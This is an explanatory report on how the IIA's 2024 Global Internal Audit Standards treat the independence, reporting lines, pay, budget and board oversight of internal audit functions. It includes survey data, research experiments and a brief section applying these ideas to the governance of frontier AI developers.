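# Independence and reporting lines of internal audit under the 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards, and how they would apply to AI developers

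## What is internal audit, and why does it matter to whom it reports?

An internal audit team checks, on the board's behalf, whether an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work as people think they do. A control is any measure that limits a risk, such as a second signature on a large payment or a lock on a server room. Banks, listed companies, charities and government departments all have internal audit teams. Titles for the head of the team vary, but the profession's term is chief audit executive.

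The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association founded in 1941 with more than 245,000 members, sets standards for the profession worldwide. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define internal auditing as an independent and objective service that provides assurance and advice.

Assurance is a statement that aims to raise someone's confidence in a subject after comparing it with established criteria. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every payment above $50,000. An internal auditor samples last year's payments, counts how many have two approvals, and asks whether the second approver had any real chance to refuse. The rule is the criterion, and any gap between the rule and what happened is a finding. Assurance involves three parties: the payments team runs the process, the auditor assesses it, and the board uses the result. Advice needs only two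 parties, as when the head of payments asks the auditor how to design a better approval form. The auditor may help, but the head of payments still decides what the form will be.

### What internal audit is not

External auditors come from outside the company, usually from an accounting firm, and in a financial audit they give an opinion on whether the company prepared its accounts according to a recognised accounting standard. They would care about the two-approver rule mainly because failures might distort the accounts. An internal auditor also wants to know whether money went to the wrong person and why nobody noticed, and may look just as closely at cybersecurity, hiring or product safety. Internal auditors can also come from outside the company, because a company can contract out its entire internal audit function. The Standards still apply when it does, and the board is still responsible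 for overseeing the work.

Compliance teams help management obey laws and internal rules. In the payments example, they might write the policy, train the staff and watch for breaches. This work is part of running the company, so internal auditors check it much as they check the payments team's work.

The phrase "internal audit" can also cause confusion at AI companies because it has two uses, which Schuett (2023) separates in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Many writers on AI use it for any audit that an organisation carries out on itself, rather than one by a third party. Employees who probe a new model for dangerous abilities before its release are doing an internal audit in that loose sense. In corporate governance, the phrase refers to a specific function, with a fixed purpose and a fixed place in the organisation, that examines the company's risk management.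 A company could have excellent model testers without having this function. Internal auditors in this second sense would ask whether the company ran the tests that its own policy requires, whether the testers had enough time, whether anyone acted on a bad result, and whether the board heard about it.

### The board's problem

Most directors are part-time. They appoint a chief executive to run the company and must then judge how well the chief executive and the other managers are running it. Nearly everything they know about this comes from those same managers. The IIA describes a normal arrangement in which management reports to the board on planned, actual and expected outcomes and on risk, and the chief executive is typically the main point of contact.

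A board can be misinformed even when nobody lies. Executives choose and summarise what goes into the board papers, and their pay and reputations depend on what those papers say. If the head of payments reports that staff follow the two-approver rule 99% of the time, she may sincerely believe it even if it is wrong, and no director is going to check the invoices. Her report still has value, since she knows the process better than anyone (the IIA counts such reports as a kind of assurance). But a board with no other source is relying on people to assess their own work. Internal audit gives the board a second source that does not run the activities it reports on. So if the auditors' budget, access and careers depend entirely on the executives whose work they examine, the board is more or less relying on those executives alone again.

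The IIA's Three Lines Model classifies the roles involved. CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance* traces the IIA's version to a 2013 paper on "three lines of defense", which the IIA revised in 2020 and last updated in September 2024. People in the first line deliver the organisation's products and services and manage the associated risks. People in the second line, such as compliance, security and risk specialists, support, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line. The board oversees all three, and external auditors and regulators provide further assurance. The lines describe roles rather than departments, and one person may hold roles in both the first and the second. A chief risk officer may even have a direct line to the board, as the law requires at some financial institutions. The IIA nevertheless holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management,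 whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. A line to the board therefore does not make a function independent unless its members also stay out of the decisions they will later assess. Schuett acknowledges that the model has critics but reports that most listed companies have adopted it.

### Two reporting lines

Internal audit usually has two reporting lines, one functional and one administrative. The IIA's *The Professional Practices Framework* (2005) defined both. Functional reporting, which the 2024 Standards also call direct reporting, is the line to the board or to its audit committee, the group of directors who oversee financial reporting, external audit and usually internal audit. The chief audit executive answers to the board or committee for the function's mandate, plan, budget and findings, and depends on it to keep the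 job. Administrative reporting is the line to a member of management, and it covers day-to-day matters such as personnel procedures, expenses and the flow of internal information. In IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2025) on reporting lines, the functional line runs to the audit committee through its chair, and the administrative line runs to the chief executive.

Under the 2024 Standards the decisions divide roughly as follows.

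| Decision | Board (functional line) | Management (administrative line) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit plan | Approves it | Receives it |
| Internal audit budget | Approves it | Handles routine budget administration |
| Hiring the chief audit executive | Authorises the appointment | Gives input |
| Dismissing the chief audit executive | Authorises the removal | Gives input |
| The chief audit executive's pay | Gives input | Decides, after asking for the board's input |
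| The chief audit executive's expenses | No set role | Approves them |

The two reporting lines overlap, particularly on the budget. The board approves it, but managers run the process through which every department gets its money. In 2005 the IIA advised that budgetary controls on the administrative side should not stop internal audit from doing its job. Such details belong in the internal audit charter, the board-approved document that sets out the function's mandate, position and reporting relationships.

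### Independence and objectivity

Reporting lines affect what the Standards call organizational independence, which is freedom from conditions that impair the internal audit function's ability to work without bias. Objectivity is an unbiased attitude in the individual auditor. It is often confused with independence, but either can exist without the other.

An auditor can lack objectivity even when the internal audit function is independent. For example, a function might report to the audit committee and have full access and a secure budget, but its head assigns the payments audit to someone who ran the payments team until eight months ago. Nobody interferes with her work. She reviews the approval process, which she designed, and finds it sound. *Standards Update*, a teaching document that compares the old and new Standards, includes the rule for this case. Auditors must not assess activities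 for which they were previously responsible, and their objectivity is presumed impaired if they had that responsibility within the previous 12 months.

Now suppose the auditor is scrupulous and has no ties to anyone, but her function answers only to the chief financial officer, who also runs the treasury department. When she asks for treasury's records, the chief financial officer tells her to wait until the year-end accounts are done. The chief financial officer then drops the audit from the plan, so the board gets no finding even though her judgement was unbiased.

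The Chartered IIA's *Independence and Objectivity*, guidance from the institute's body for the UK and Ireland, treats the two as interdependent, and in practice one does affect the other. The IIA's 2017 *Standard 1110* guide shows how pay can affect an auditor's judgement: if her bonus depends heavily on satisfaction surveys filled in by the departments she audits, she may hesitate to report anything that would upset them. Still, a better reporting line helps most when the chief financial officer has blocked an auditor's work. It does little for an auditor reviewing something she designed herself, where the remedies include rotating staff and disclosing conflicts of interest.

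### Why not a single line?

If internal audit reports only to management, managers can silence it without dismissing anyone. The IIA includes the usual ways of doing this in its examples of impairment, meaning facts or appearances that threaten independence. Managers may try to narrow a scope the board has approved, restrict access to records or people, or press auditors to change a finding. The budget may also shrink until the team cannot do what its charter promises. If auditors cannot reach the directors themselves, the board may be unable to tell a suppressed finding from a clean result. This is why the Standards provide for the chief audit executive to meet the board without senior management present.

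Internal audit still needs ties to management, because a team whose only superior is a committee of part-time directors would have trouble getting anything done inside the company. It could learn of a new product after the launch, and a department head could ignore its emails for weeks. The IIA argued in its 2017 guide that reporting administratively to a senior executive gives the chief audit executive enough status to work without obstruction and to raise difficult issues with other leaders. A controller or mid-level manager is not a suitable superior, partly because auditors may routinely have to examine that person's work. An IIA-Australia *Factsheet* (2025) on job status similarly argues that the head of internal audit should be senior enough to challenge executives. Auditors who never talk to managers will also plan their work around an out-of-date picture of the business, and the IIA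 warns in its Three Lines Model that independence "does not imply isolation".

The IIA prefers that the head of internal audit report administratively to the chief executive. It counts it as a possible impairment when internal auditors examine an activity run by the senior executive to whom their head reports administratively, such as treasury when that executive is the chief financial officer. It expressly exempts the chief executive from this rule. Some exemption is probably unavoidable, since everything in a company ultimately reports to the chief executive, who also has less at stake in any one department than the person who runs it. But when the chief executive's own decisions are the problem, internal audit's independence depends entirely on its reporting line to the board.

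According to the Chartered IIA's guidance for audit leaders, people easily overstep the two reporting lines, and an internal audit function can lose its independence even when both lines appear to be in place on paper.

### From "dual reporting" to the 2024 text

The idea of two reporting lines is older than the current Standards. In the IIA's 2005 framework, the standard itself was only that the chief audit executive should report to a level that allows internal audit to accomplish its responsibilities. In the attached practice advisories, which were recommendations, the IIA called functional reporting to the board and administrative reporting to the chief executive the ideal, and accepted other arrangements if the two lines stayed distinct. The advisories differed slightly on the board's role. In one, the board concurred in the appointment or removal of the chief audit executive, while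 in the next it approved all such decisions and the executive's annual pay.

By the 2017 edition, the idea had moved into the Standards themselves. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which matches each old provision to its closest successor, reproduces the 2017 sentence that independence "can be achieved through a dual-reporting relationship". It also reproduces examples of functional reporting, in which the board approves the charter, plan and budget, and the appointment, removal and pay of the chief audit executive.

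The IIA published the new Standards on 9 January 2024 and gave the profession a year to adapt (Chartered IIA, *Effective date for conformance 9 January 2025*). The new text omits the earlier sentence about dual reporting. Its nearest counterpart, according to the IIA, is a passage on direct accountability to the board. The direct relationship with the board is now one of the "essential conditions", which the board and senior management must meet for internal audit to be effective. The administrative reporting line appears in the accompanying advice, which describes it as common and most effective when it runs to the chief executive. The IIA has thus emphasised the board's side of the arrangement, except that the board now gives input on the chief audit executive's pay instead of approving it. An executive who cannot dismiss the chief audit executive may still be able to withhold a raise,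 which is an odd gap in a text so concerned with independence.

### Why the question arises at AI developers

The board's information problem is acute at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Schuett, who argues that these companies need internal audit, notes that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably in a new model and go undetected. Few directors could check what executives tell them about the tests. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture the internal audit function, so the reporting line matters from the first day. It is harder to decide whom internal audit should report to at these companies than at an ordinary one. The IIA defines the board as the highest body charged with governance or, if an organisation has several governing bodies, whichever has the authority to give internal audit its role and powers.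 At some AI developers, a corporate board shares power with a safety committee, a nonprofit, a trust, a founder or a parent company, and it is not obvious which of them would count as the board under this definition.

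## What do the 2024 Standards require of the board, management and the head of internal audit?

The rules on reporting lines are in Domain III, one of five domains in the IIA's Standards. Its three principles cover how a board authorises internal audit, positions it independently and oversees it. The principles contain nine standards, each with stronger and weaker provisions.

The Standards state requirements with the word "must", which the IIA defines as unconditional. After the requirements come "considerations for implementation", which use "should" for preferred practices and "may" for optional ones, and then examples of evidence, such as board minutes, that an internal audit function could show an assessor. Domain III also lists essential conditions separately for the board and senior management. The requirements apply to the chief audit executive, while the essential conditions describe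 what directors and executives do, without using the word "must".

For example, the chief audit executive must write the internal audit charter and discuss it with the board and senior management, and the board's approval of it is an essential condition. A chief audit executive who never writes a charter has broken a requirement. If the board never approves the charter, that condition is unmet, and the chief audit executive must raise the matter with the board.

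### How the board's duties became conditions

The IIA (2023) used much blunter language about boards in its consultation draft than in the final Standards. Under the draft, the board "must" approve the mandate and "must ensure" that internal audit has unrestricted access to records and people, and sufficient resources. The draft also made the board responsible for ensuring that internal audit conformed with the Standards. In the final version, the chief audit executive has that responsibility, and the board is responsible for supporting and overseeing the function.

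According to the IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024), 72% of the 1,612 survey respondents agreed with Domain III and 16% disagreed, the weakest result of the five domains. Disagreement reached 34% on the principle that the board authorises internal audit, the highest for any of the 15 principles. But only 205 people answered that optional question, and people with a complaint were probably more likely to answer it, so the 16% is a better guide to general opinion.

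The objectors argued that internal auditors cannot control what a board does. Others wanted the text to recognise senior management's role. The IIA responded by turning the board's duties into essential conditions, adding conditions for senior management, and rewriting the requirements to address the chief audit executive. It decided against a second round of comment, on the grounds that the revised text was no stricter than the draft and contained no new content. The first claim is easy to accept for boards, but the second seems overstated, because the lists of conditions for senior management had no real counterpart in the draft.

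### Who counts as the board

How these requirements apply depends on which body counts as the "board". The IIA's basic definition is the "highest-level body charged with governance", which covers audit committees as well as full boards of directors. It can also cover trustees, elected officials, political appointees and any other body with the relevant governance powers.

If several bodies govern an organisation, "board" means the one or ones that can give internal audit its authority. If there is no such body, it means whatever group or person acts as the highest governing body. The IIA gives the head of the organisation and senior management as examples. In that case, the functional and administrative reporting lines could both end with the same person.

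The 2023 draft was more definite about organisations with several governing bodies. It listed the nonexecutive or supervisory board, so a chief audit executive would have looked for a body without executives on it. Some commenters thought the definition did not work in every country's governance structures, and the IIA added text to make it more inclusive. The final definition fits more organisations but is less useful in a disputed case. It refers to the body with authority over internal audit, which is little help if nobody has settled who has that authority. Where the structure departs from the definition, perhaps because a trust or nonprofit sits above the company, the chief audit executive should document the structure and explain how it fits.

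### Mandate and charter

The mandate is internal audit's authority, role and responsibilities. The charter records the mandate and adds other provisions. Of the 359 people who rated the draft's requirements on the mandate, 39% disagreed with them, and the most common complaint was that separate terms for "mandate" and "charter" were unnecessary. The IIA kept both terms and moved the standards on them next to each other. The distinction is useful in the public sector, where a law may set the mandate before anyone writes a charter.

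At a minimum, the IIA requires the charter to contain:

- the purpose of internal auditing
- a commitment to adhere to the Standards
- the mandate, including the scope and types of services, and the board's responsibilities and expectations of management's support
- the function's position in the organisation and its reporting relationships

The IIA also advises that the charter explain how the administrative reporting line works, such as who approves the chief audit executive's expenses and how the performance review is done. These details matter when a dispute arises. If the charter does not specify who reviews the chief audit executive's performance, the task will probably fall to whichever executive normally does reviews.

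In the 2017 text, which the IIA's mapping compares with the 2024 text, the chief audit executive presented the charter to senior management and the board for approval, and the board had the final say. The 2024 text modestly strengthens the board's role, because senior management now contributes its expectations and only the board approves the charter.

A charter can also go out of date. Suppose a supermarket chain's charter limits internal audit to its shops and warehouses, and the chain then buys a consumer lender. Unless someone changes the charter, the auditors have no authority to look at the loans. The IIA requires the chief audit executive to assess periodically whether such changes mean the mandate should be discussed again. It advises making this assessment formally at least once a year, and mentions acquisitions, new directors or executives, and new laws as possible triggers for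 a discussion.

### Access and private meetings

Under the condition on access, the board works with senior management to ensure that internal audit has unrestricted access to the data, records, people and property it needs. The IIA counts management's failure to supply requested information on time as interference, even without an outright refusal. For example, an auditor who receives payment records four months late may find that the staff who approved the payments have left.

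Another condition is that the board asks both senior management and the chief audit executive whether any restriction on scope, access, authority or resources limits the internal audit function. Directors should ask without waiting for a complaint. Asking both is sensible because the board can then investigate any point on which their answers differ.

The IIA advises the board to meet privately with the chief audit executive at least once a year and calls quarterly meetings a leading practice, often as a closed session after a scheduled board meeting. If every audit committee meeting ends with ten minutes in private, executives cannot infer from a private session that an auditor has found something, as they might if the session were specially requested.

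The chief audit executive should normally tell senior management what was discussed in these meetings, except where doing so would be inappropriate, for example if the discussion concerned an executive's misconduct. The IIA also requires the chief audit executive to coordinate internal audit's communications to the board with senior management. This is reasonable, since directors gain little from two reports that contradict each other for no good reason. But coordination also gives executives early notice of criticism, and a chief audit executive needs some courage to withhold it.

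### Appointment, removal and the annual confirmation

Standard 7.1, on organizational independence, sets the most conditions for the board. The board establishes a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive and requires that they be senior enough to raise matters directly with senior management and escalate them to the board. It also authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, with input from senior management.

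The IIA advises directors to discuss the qualifications they want in a chief audit executive, consider reading candidates' résumés, and take part in interviews before the appointment. Under Standard 7.2, the board approves the chief audit executive's roles and identifies the competencies needed for them. These typically include knowledge of the Standards, experience running an audit function, leadership, industry experience, and a professional credential such as the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor designation. A board may choose someone from another field if the rest of the team has the skills that person lacks. The chief audit executive must help the board understand what qualifications the job requires, but a board that relies only on the current one for this advice is unlikely to learn that it has the wrong person.

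The Standards cover removal in much less detail. They set no grounds for dismissal and no fixed term, and they do not require the organisation to tell anyone outside it why the chief audit executive left. A chief executive could call the chief audit executive a poor fit, and the board could authorise the dismissal on that basis. The protection is that the chief executive has to put the case to directors, who can ask the chief audit executive in private for another account. If the post falls vacant, the board should appoint an interim replacement, so the chief executive should not fill the post alone.

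At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that internal audit is organizationally independent. The 2017 Standards also required this, but the IIA now specifies that the confirmation includes any incidents that may have impaired independence, in fact or appearance, and any response to them. If the governing structure itself limits independence, the chief audit executive must document which features do so and which safeguards might help. Any nonaudit roles the chief audit executive holds, such as running compliance, also need safeguards.

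Auditors may discover an impairment only after finishing a report. For example, they might give payments a clean report and then learn that a manager had withheld a folder of failed approvals. The IIA advises the chief audit executive to raise the impairment with the payments team's managers, the board, senior management or anyone else affected, and to decide what to do about the report. Reissuing it would be embarrassing, but directors would keep relying on it if it were left alone.

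### What happened to the board's control over pay

The IIA's mapping of the old provision to the new one shows that the 2024 Standards replaced board approval of the chief audit executive's pay with board input. The corresponding condition for senior management is to ask for the board's input on both pay and performance evaluation. The 2023 draft differed from both the old provision and the final one.

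| Subject | 2017 Standards | 2023 draft | 2024 Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Board approves (an example of functional reporting) | Board must approve the decision or take part in it | Board authorises |
| Pay | Board approves (an example of functional reporting) | Board must approve the decision or take part in it | Board gives input to management |
| Access | Charter authorises it | Board must ensure it | Board works with management to enable it |
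| Resources | Board approves the budget and asks about limits (examples of functional reporting) | Board approves the budget and must ensure resources are sufficient | Board approves the budget and collaborates with management to provide sufficient resources |

The IIA's draft covered the appointment, removal, evaluation and pay of the head of internal audit in one sentence, and let the board "approve and/or participate in" all of them. A board could have met that requirement by attending a meeting where the chief executive announced a dismissal. The final text separates the decisions and gives the board a stronger role in dismissal, but a weaker one in pay, than the draft did.

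The reason is unclear. The IIA sorted the public comments into 12 major and 36 additional themes, and none is specifically about the chief audit executive's pay. The general objection to giving boards duties may have been enough. The reason may also be practical. The new text expects the company's ordinary personnel processes to handle that pay, and few boards want to run a salary scale for one employee, though a board can approve one person's pay without running the scale.

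The loss is smaller than the new wording suggests, because the 2017 provision was only an example. Boards also keep some influence through Standard 8.3, under which the board approves internal audit's performance objectives at least once a year and assesses the chief audit executive each year with senior management. Domain III does not prevent a company from writing board approval of pay into its charter, which would be wise for a company that wants its auditors to challenge executives.

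### When the superior is also the auditee

The IIA prefers that the chief audit executive report administratively to the chief executive, which the considerations to Standard 7.1 describe as a "leading practice". The chief audit executive may report to another senior officer if the company puts appropriate safeguards in place. Because this preference is a consideration and not a requirement, a company has not broken the Standards just because its chief audit executive reports administratively to the chief financial officer.

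The arrangement is still awkward because a chief financial officer may run treasury, payroll, tax and the accounts, where an auditor would look for missing money. Audits of a superior's departments are a possible impairment, so the problem could affect a large part of the audit plan. The chief financial officer also usually runs the budget process, and so influences how much auditing can be done.

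The IIA does not prescribe safeguards for this case, but its rule for nonaudit roles suggests hiring an outside assurance provider who reports independently to the board. The board could use such a provider for treasury and the other finance audits. It could also receive the draft finance reports at the same time as the chief financial officer, or have another executive review the chief audit executive's performance. But if the company needs all of these safeguards, moving the reporting line would be simpler.

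Moving the reporting line to the chief executive does not fully remove the conflict, although the Standards exempt that case. The exemption was not in the 2023 draft, where the example of impairment covered activities under any senior executive to whom the chief audit executive reported administratively. The final version added the words "(non-CEO)", which made the example consistent with the preferred reporting line.

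### Disagreements and resources

Internal auditors and executives often disagree about whether a finding is fair, and they usually settle it themselves. The IIA advises the chief audit executive to discuss a disagreement with senior management before going to the board, so that directors get accurate facts and hear management's view. If the disagreement may affect internal audit's ability to do its job, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts and circumstances, and the board then considers whether to intervene.

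Directors can make this easier by agreeing in advance what they want to hear about. Under Standard 8.1, the board sets expectations for how often the chief audit executive reports, which issues are escalated to the board and how. The board might require any risk above its stated tolerance to reach the audit committee within a week, whatever management thinks of it. The chief audit executive then wouldn't have to choose each time between loyalty to a colleague and candour with the board.

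The IIA's draft of this standard advised boards to gain reasonable confidence that senior management was not restricting or modifying the chief audit executive's reports in a way that changed their meaning. The final standard still provides for direct communication but omits this useful advice.

The chief audit executive must evaluate whether the internal audit function has enough resources to fulfil its mandate and complete its plan. If it does not, she must develop a strategy for getting more and tell the board how the shortage will affect the function's work. The board discusses resources with her at least once a year, covering both staff numbers and skills, because a team of accountants may be large enough but lack the expertise to audit a chemical plant.

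After some commenters opposed requiring the board to approve internal audit's budget, the IIA reworded the requirement so that the chief audit executive "must seek" the board's approval, because she cannot control which body grants it. The Standards still list approving the budget among the board's essential conditions.

### When the board refuses a condition

The IIA sets out a procedure for when the board or senior management disagrees with an essential condition. The chief audit executive must first explain, with examples, how the condition's absence could affect internal audit's work or its conformance with particular standards. She should also discuss alternatives that may achieve the same result. The next step depends on whether she agrees with the board and management.

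For example, if a charity's main funder fixes every department's budget by contract, the board cannot meaningfully approve internal audit's budget. It could still ask the funder for more audit money and have the chief audit executive list each year the risks that the budget leaves uncovered. If all sides agree that these steps compensate for the missing approval, the chief audit executive must document the reasons and the alternative, and the function may still conform with the Standards.

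Suppose a board refuses to meet the chief audit executive in private because the chief executive finds such meetings insulting, and the board offers no alternative. If the chief audit executive concludes that the function cannot conform, the IIA says she should document why the board will not meet the condition, share the document with the board and senior management, and make it available to the outsider who assesses the function's quality at least every five years. The text uses "must" for the record when she agrees with the board and only "should" when she does not, although the second record matters more. Standard 4.1 partly makes up for this because it requires her to document and communicate any inability to conform with a requirement.

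The procedure resembles the "conform or explain" approach that commenters suggested to the IIA fairly often, mainly for small and public-sector functions. Its weakness is that the chief audit executive alone decides whether an alternative is good enough, even though the board that proposes it can remove her and the executives who favour it influence her pay. A weak chief audit executive could record every refusal as an agreed alternative.

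### Can a professional body bind a board?

The survey respondents who objected to duties for boards had a point, because the IIA lacks authority over boards. Directors get their powers and duties from company law, the company's constitution and, in some industries, a regulator. The IIA is a membership association that can expel a member or withdraw a credential but cannot make a board hold a meeting. It more or less conceded this when it replaced "must" with essential conditions.

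People still misread Domain III. Swale Borough Council, a local authority in England, told its audit committee in a briefing that the committee will "now have to conform with the Essential Requirements" of the domain. That phrase merges the requirements, which fall on the chief audit executive, with the essential conditions, which describe the board's part. Another rule may oblige a council to follow the Standards, but the IIA's text alone does not.

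The objection has limited force, however, because a professional body can define what its members may describe as conformance without having power over anyone else. If a board will not take responsibility for authorising the removal of its chief audit executive, she can decline to claim that her function conforms, whatever the directors think of the IIA. The board can also bind itself by approving the charter, which must contain a commitment to the Standards and set out the board's own responsibilities. It can change its mind later, but it would then have to amend the charter.

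Not all directors resented the IIA's draft requirements for boards. The Institute of Directors in New Zealand agreed that boards are responsible for approving the mandate, and it accepted the proposed requirement that they consider information from the chief audit executive. This is only one organisation's submission, so it does not establish what boards in general think.

A more serious difficulty is that a refusal may have no consequences. The board and senior management receive the record of it, but they already know what they refused. The external assessor may also see the record, but the assessor's results go to the board. At a private company where no regulator asks for these documents, the board could ignore an essential condition for years without anyone outside finding out. The conditions therefore work best on directors who want good internal audit but had not realised what it required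 of them. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive’s Guide to Domain III* describes a three-way partnership between the chief audit executive, the board and senior management, which assumes that all three want to take part.

### An example: management proposes a 40 percent cut

Suppose a manufacturer's internal audit function has a budget of $2.5 million. About $500,000 pays for the chief audit executive, software and training, and each of the year's 20 planned audits costs $100,000. The audit committee, acting as the board, has approved the plan and the budget. The chief audit executive reports administratively to the chief financial officer, who now proposes to cut the budget by 40 percent, or $1 million. The fixed costs would stay the same, so only $1 million would remain for audits, enough for half of the 20 planned.

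The chief audit executive sees that the function clearly can't complete the plan. To find out whether it can still fulfill its mandate, she checks the charter, which commits the function to yearly assurance on plant safety. Several of the ten audits she would have to drop are plant safety audits, so the cut affects the mandate too.

She then needs a strategy for the shortage. The IIA mentions outsourcing, guest auditors from elsewhere in the organisation, better technology, and reliance on other assurance providers. Suppose she can rely on outside inspectors' existing work in place of two of the lost audits, and an engineer borrowed from another department makes a third possible at almost no cost. Seven audits would still have no funding.

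Next she talks to the chief financial officer, who explains that sales have collapsed and every department is losing 40 percent. The board should hear this, because a cut to every department looks different from one that follows a critical report on the finance department. But in the IIA's example of an impaired budget, the test is whether the function can still fulfil its responsibilities under the charter. The motive doesn't matter, because a cut made in good faith can also leave the plants unaudited. The IIA sets no percentage at which a cut becomes an impairment.

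She must then promptly tell the board and senior management what the shortage would mean. A useful paper would list the seven audits, the risk behind each one and the chief financial officer's reasons for the cut. She can expand on it in a private session. This may be the hardest step for her, because the chief financial officer, whose proposal she is opposing, may also decide her raise, with only input from the board.

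The committee could refuse the cut and keep the approved budget. It could restore $700,000 to pay for the seven audits, which would reduce the cut from 40 percent to 12 percent. It could also accept the whole cut and narrow the charter so that internal audit no longer promises yearly assurance on plant safety. That may be unwise, but the directors would have chosen it knowingly, and the charter would match what internal audit can do.

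The worst choice would be to accept the cut and leave the charter unchanged. The charter would then commit internal audit to work it cannot do, which matches the IIA's example of a budget impairment. The chief audit executive would have to report the impairment and include it in her annual confirmation, along with any safeguards. Because the board would also be failing to help provide sufficient resources, she would follow the procedure for a refused condition by explaining the effect, discussing alternatives and documenting the outcome. If she found the alternatives inadequate, she could conclude that the function does not conform with the Standards. The company would still not have to restore the $1 million.

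The chief financial officer could also get much the same result without asking the committee, by leaving the budget at $2.5 million and freezing recruitment. Internal audit could then not replace the auditors who left or spend the money approved for them. A committee that sees only the approved figure would have no reason to think anything had changed. The IIA advises chief audit executives to compare planned with actual spending from time to time and to analyse large differences.

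## Do reporting lines change what internal auditors find and report?

Most heads of internal audit in North America already have the functional reporting line that the Standards describe. In late 2025 the Internal Audit Foundation, which does research in partnership with the IIA, surveyed the most senior internal auditor at each of 373 organisations, nearly all of them in the United States and Canada. Its *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) found that 85% of these auditors report functionally to an audit committee, board or similar body. Administrative reporting lines vary much more.

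| Sector | Functional line to the board or audit committee | Administrative line to the chief executive | Administrative line to the chief financial officer | Administrative line to another executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 95% | 47% | 21% | 28% |
| Publicly traded | 95% | 9% | 78% | 11% |
| Privately held | 83% | 7% | 65% | 28% |
| Nonprofit | 79% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| Public sector | 67% | 60% | 9% | 25% |
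| All | 85% | 35% | 38% | 23% |

The chief executive column includes presidents and political bodies. The few respondents not counted in the administrative columns report to a board or audit committee. Financial firms have their own row, so the other sector rows don't include them. The rows for private companies and nonprofits cover only about 30 organisations each.

The IIA prefers that the chief audit executive report administratively to the chief executive, but this is rare at listed companies outside finance. At these companies, 95% of chief audit executives report functionally to a board and 78% report administratively to the chief financial officer, so at least 73% do both. The overall share who report to the chief executive was also 35% in the previous year's edition. *What Lies Beneath the Pulse*, a column in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, called that "not good enough".

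These figures show how chief audit executives describe their reporting lines, not necessarily who makes the decisions. The Foundation's definition of functional reporting includes oversight of the chief audit executive's evaluation and pay. Yet when the Institute of Internal Auditors surveyed the profession worldwide in 2015, 61% of chief audit executives in North America said management was ultimately responsible for evaluating them. Management also made the final decision on appointing 35% of chief audit executives worldwide, and 51% of those in the public sector. Simon Nyazenga, an audit executive at a mining company in Zimbabwe, told the institute that management most often does the evaluation and the audit committee usually accepts it. Practice may have improved since 2015, but a functional line can exist on an organisation chart while executives do much of the work it assigns to the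 board.

### What lenders believe

Lenders, who rely on company accounts, care about reporting lines. James (2003), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Structure on Perceived Financial Statement Fraud Prevention*, surveyed lending officers, who considered in-house internal audit departments less able to protect against fraudulent accounts if those departments reported to senior management. Contracting the work out may not raise lenders' confidence much. James found that they may credit an outside team with more expertise but expect it to know less about the company.

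These results measure confidence in internal audit, not its quality. Lenders can't see whether an auditor softened a finding. They may trust auditors who report to the board simply because they have heard, as most people in finance have, that auditors should.

### Are auditors more candid with an audit committee?

Researchers usually test the effect on auditors by giving them an invented case. All participants read about the same company, but some learn that internal audit reports to management and others that it reports to the audit committee. If researchers assign the versions at random, a clear difference in answers should come from the reporting line and not from the kind of company the participants work for.

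Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, ran an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud. Auditors gave lower ratings when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management, and they perceived more personal threat in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. The usual argument for a line to the board predicts the opposite, that auditors who report to the committee will give higher ratings because managers have less power to suppress or punish bad news.

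The consequences of a high rating make this less strange. Suppose an auditor suspects that someone is inflating sales, and privately puts the risk of fraud at 8 out of 10. If she tells the finance director, the two of them may go through the invoices and settle the matter in an afternoon. If she tells the audit committee, the directors may question the chief executive and hire outside lawyers. She might well give the committee a 6 instead, because a false alarm would embarrass her colleagues, and even if she is right they will know who started it.

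Norman and colleagues also tried a technique from external auditing, in which the auditor breaks fraud risk into components and rates each one. It did not help internal auditors as expected, so a better rating form is unlikely to overcome their reluctance.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions because it compared reporting to the committee with reporting to management, whereas under the Standards a chief audit executive deals with both. The committee was also invented, so it had no history with the auditor. A real committee may have met her privately every quarter for years and backed her in an earlier dispute, or it may have been hostile to her predecessor.

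It is also hard to know which rating was better, because an invented company has no true risk of fraud to check the ratings against. An auditor might reasonably want more evidence before she alarms a board, though researchers in this field tend to treat a higher, "more conservative" rating as a sign of quality. Norman and colleagues' result is worrying because they trace the lower ratings to personal threat, which is a bad reason to change a rating.

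A 2012 doctoral experiment, also with practising internal auditors, produced results closer to what the profession expects. The auditors rated control risk (the risk that a company's controls will fail to stop or catch a problem) higher when the chief audit executive reported primarily to the chair of the audit committee. They also rated fraud risk higher, but that difference was only marginally significant, so chance could more easily explain it.

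The same experiment varied whether internal audit published a report for people outside the company. Auditors rated fraud risk higher when the published report gave assurance on the company's controls than when it only described internal audit's activities or when there was no report. Auditors may therefore become more cautious when outsiders will rely on their opinion, regardless of whom they report to.

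The two experiments are hard to reconcile. Their results may differ because in the 2012 case the head of the department reported to the committee, so an ordinary auditor could give a high rating and leave her boss to deliver it. The threat that Norman and colleagues describe comes from reporting a high risk to the committee directly. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, a reporting line to the board helps junior auditors most when their chief audit executive is willing to report bad news.

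### Auditors who hope to become managers

Some companies use internal audit to train future managers. Promising employees spend a few years there and then move into management elsewhere in the company. They learn a lot about the business, and the company gets managers who understand controls. But an auditor who hopes to work for the head of sales next year has a good reason not to annoy him, even if internal audit reports to the board.

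Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) tested the effects of career hopes and reporting lines together in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*. They asked 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry to advise on a major investment that management favoured but the audit committee did not. The auditors rated the business risks and then made an overall recommendation.

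When internal audit was a training ground, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the audit committee did. Otherwise, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. So reporting to the committee seemed to help where auditors had the most to gain from pleasing managers.

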